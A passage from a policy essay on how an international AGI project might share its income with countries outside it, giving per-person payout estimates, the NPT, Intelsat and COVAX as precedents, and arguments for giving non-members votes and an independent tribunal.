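Proposals also differ on who should receive the benefits. MAGIC would share them among the countries that sign its treaty. Forethought would also include non-members in good standing. Both would reward governments that cooperate, so a farmer in China might get nothing because a company in Beijing kept training AI models.

Gabriel and Kasirzadeh argue instead that everyone has a moral claim to benefit materially from advanced technology. They admit that the human rights argument is strongest for people with urgent needs and weakens once those needs are met, so they add other arguments, including that where a person is born is a matter of luck and that every invention builds on knowledge from around the world. *When Do AI Gains Become Broadly Shareable?* (2025) also rejects the idea that only a company's home country has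 a claim on its profits, since people in many countries may have supplied the labour, data and materials. A treaty could respect both views by making payments to governments conditional while giving everyone new medicines and basic services.

### What a share of the income would come to

The next table assumes that Forethought's nine founding countries run the project and that about 7.5 billion people live outside them. It also assumes that the project distributes the whole stated share in equal cash payments, with no administrative costs. Income means what is left after the project pays its own costs.

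| Yearly income | 1% share, per person | 10% share, per person |
|---|---|---|
| $1 trillion | $1.33 | $13.30 |
| $10 trillion | $13.30 | $133 |
| $100 trillion | $133 | $1,330 |

The amount in the last row is close to the value of everything the world produces today, so it applies only if AGI transforms the economy. Even at $10 trillion a year, a 10 per cent share would be $1 trillion, or $133 for each person. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh report that one person in ten lives on the equivalent of less than $3 a day, or $1,095 a year. If the project paid the $1 trillion only to the poorest 800 million people, each would get $1,250. But richer countries outside the project, which are the most able to build a rival, would then get nothing.

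The definition of income matters as much as the percentage. If the project earned $10 trillion and spent it all on larger training runs, a 10 per cent share of the profits would be worth nothing. The treaty should therefore promise a share of revenue, or at least a minimum payment.

Forethought proposes giving countries outside the founding group 10 per cent of what the project makes, with half divided equally among countries and half by population. If the project made $1 trillion and all 184 UN members outside the founding group qualified, each country would get about $272 million from the equal half. That is about $27,000 per person in Tuvalu and 19 cents per person in India. The half divided by population would add less than $7 per person. A flat minimum for small states, with the rest divided by population, would be much easier to defend.

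### Would benefits without a vote be enough?

Nobody seems to have asked people outside the leading countries whether they would accept an AGI they had no say over in return for a share of its income, so the evidence is indirect.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty gives some reason to think they might. Nearly every country without nuclear weapons joined it, in return for peaceful nuclear technology and a promise that the nuclear powers would work towards disarmament. But these countries did not accept benefits alone, because they also gained security from their neighbours' promises not to acquire nuclear weapons, and they have votes at the IAEA.

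Satellite communication is a less encouraging precedent. Intelsat offered its members a share of the profits and some votes, but the Soviet Union and its allies built a rival network called Intersputnik. A government with enough money and engineers may prefer its own system to a minor role in someone else's.

The Covid-19 pandemic showed how weak a promise to share benefits can be. COVAX, an international programme for sharing vaccines, aimed to deliver two billion doses by the end of 2021 and delivered fewer than half of them. Rich countries had bought up early supplies, and India restricted exports from its largest manufacturer when its own cases surged. Countries that relied on COVAX had no vote on either decision. An AGI project under pressure could similarly put its own members first.

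Dennis and colleagues help explain why cash might not satisfy people. Some want AI to make poor countries richer, and money would help with that. Others want those countries to shape the technology and depend less on foreigners, which money alone would not achieve. A powerful state could also threaten to withhold benefits from a government that opposed it. Dennis and colleagues therefore want poorer countries to be represented wherever governments make decisions about AI. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh likewise treat a claim to share in a technology's benefits as separate from any right to a say in how people govern it, so payment would not remove that right.

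At a minimum, countries outside the project should have a vote on the rules that govern their benefits. Under Forethought's plan, a country that criticised the project could lose its good standing in a single vote, and would then lose its income from the project, its access to the AGI and its trade in AI products. An independent tribunal, with judges chosen partly by the non-members, should instead decide whether a country loses its good standing, and the payments should continue until the tribunal rules.
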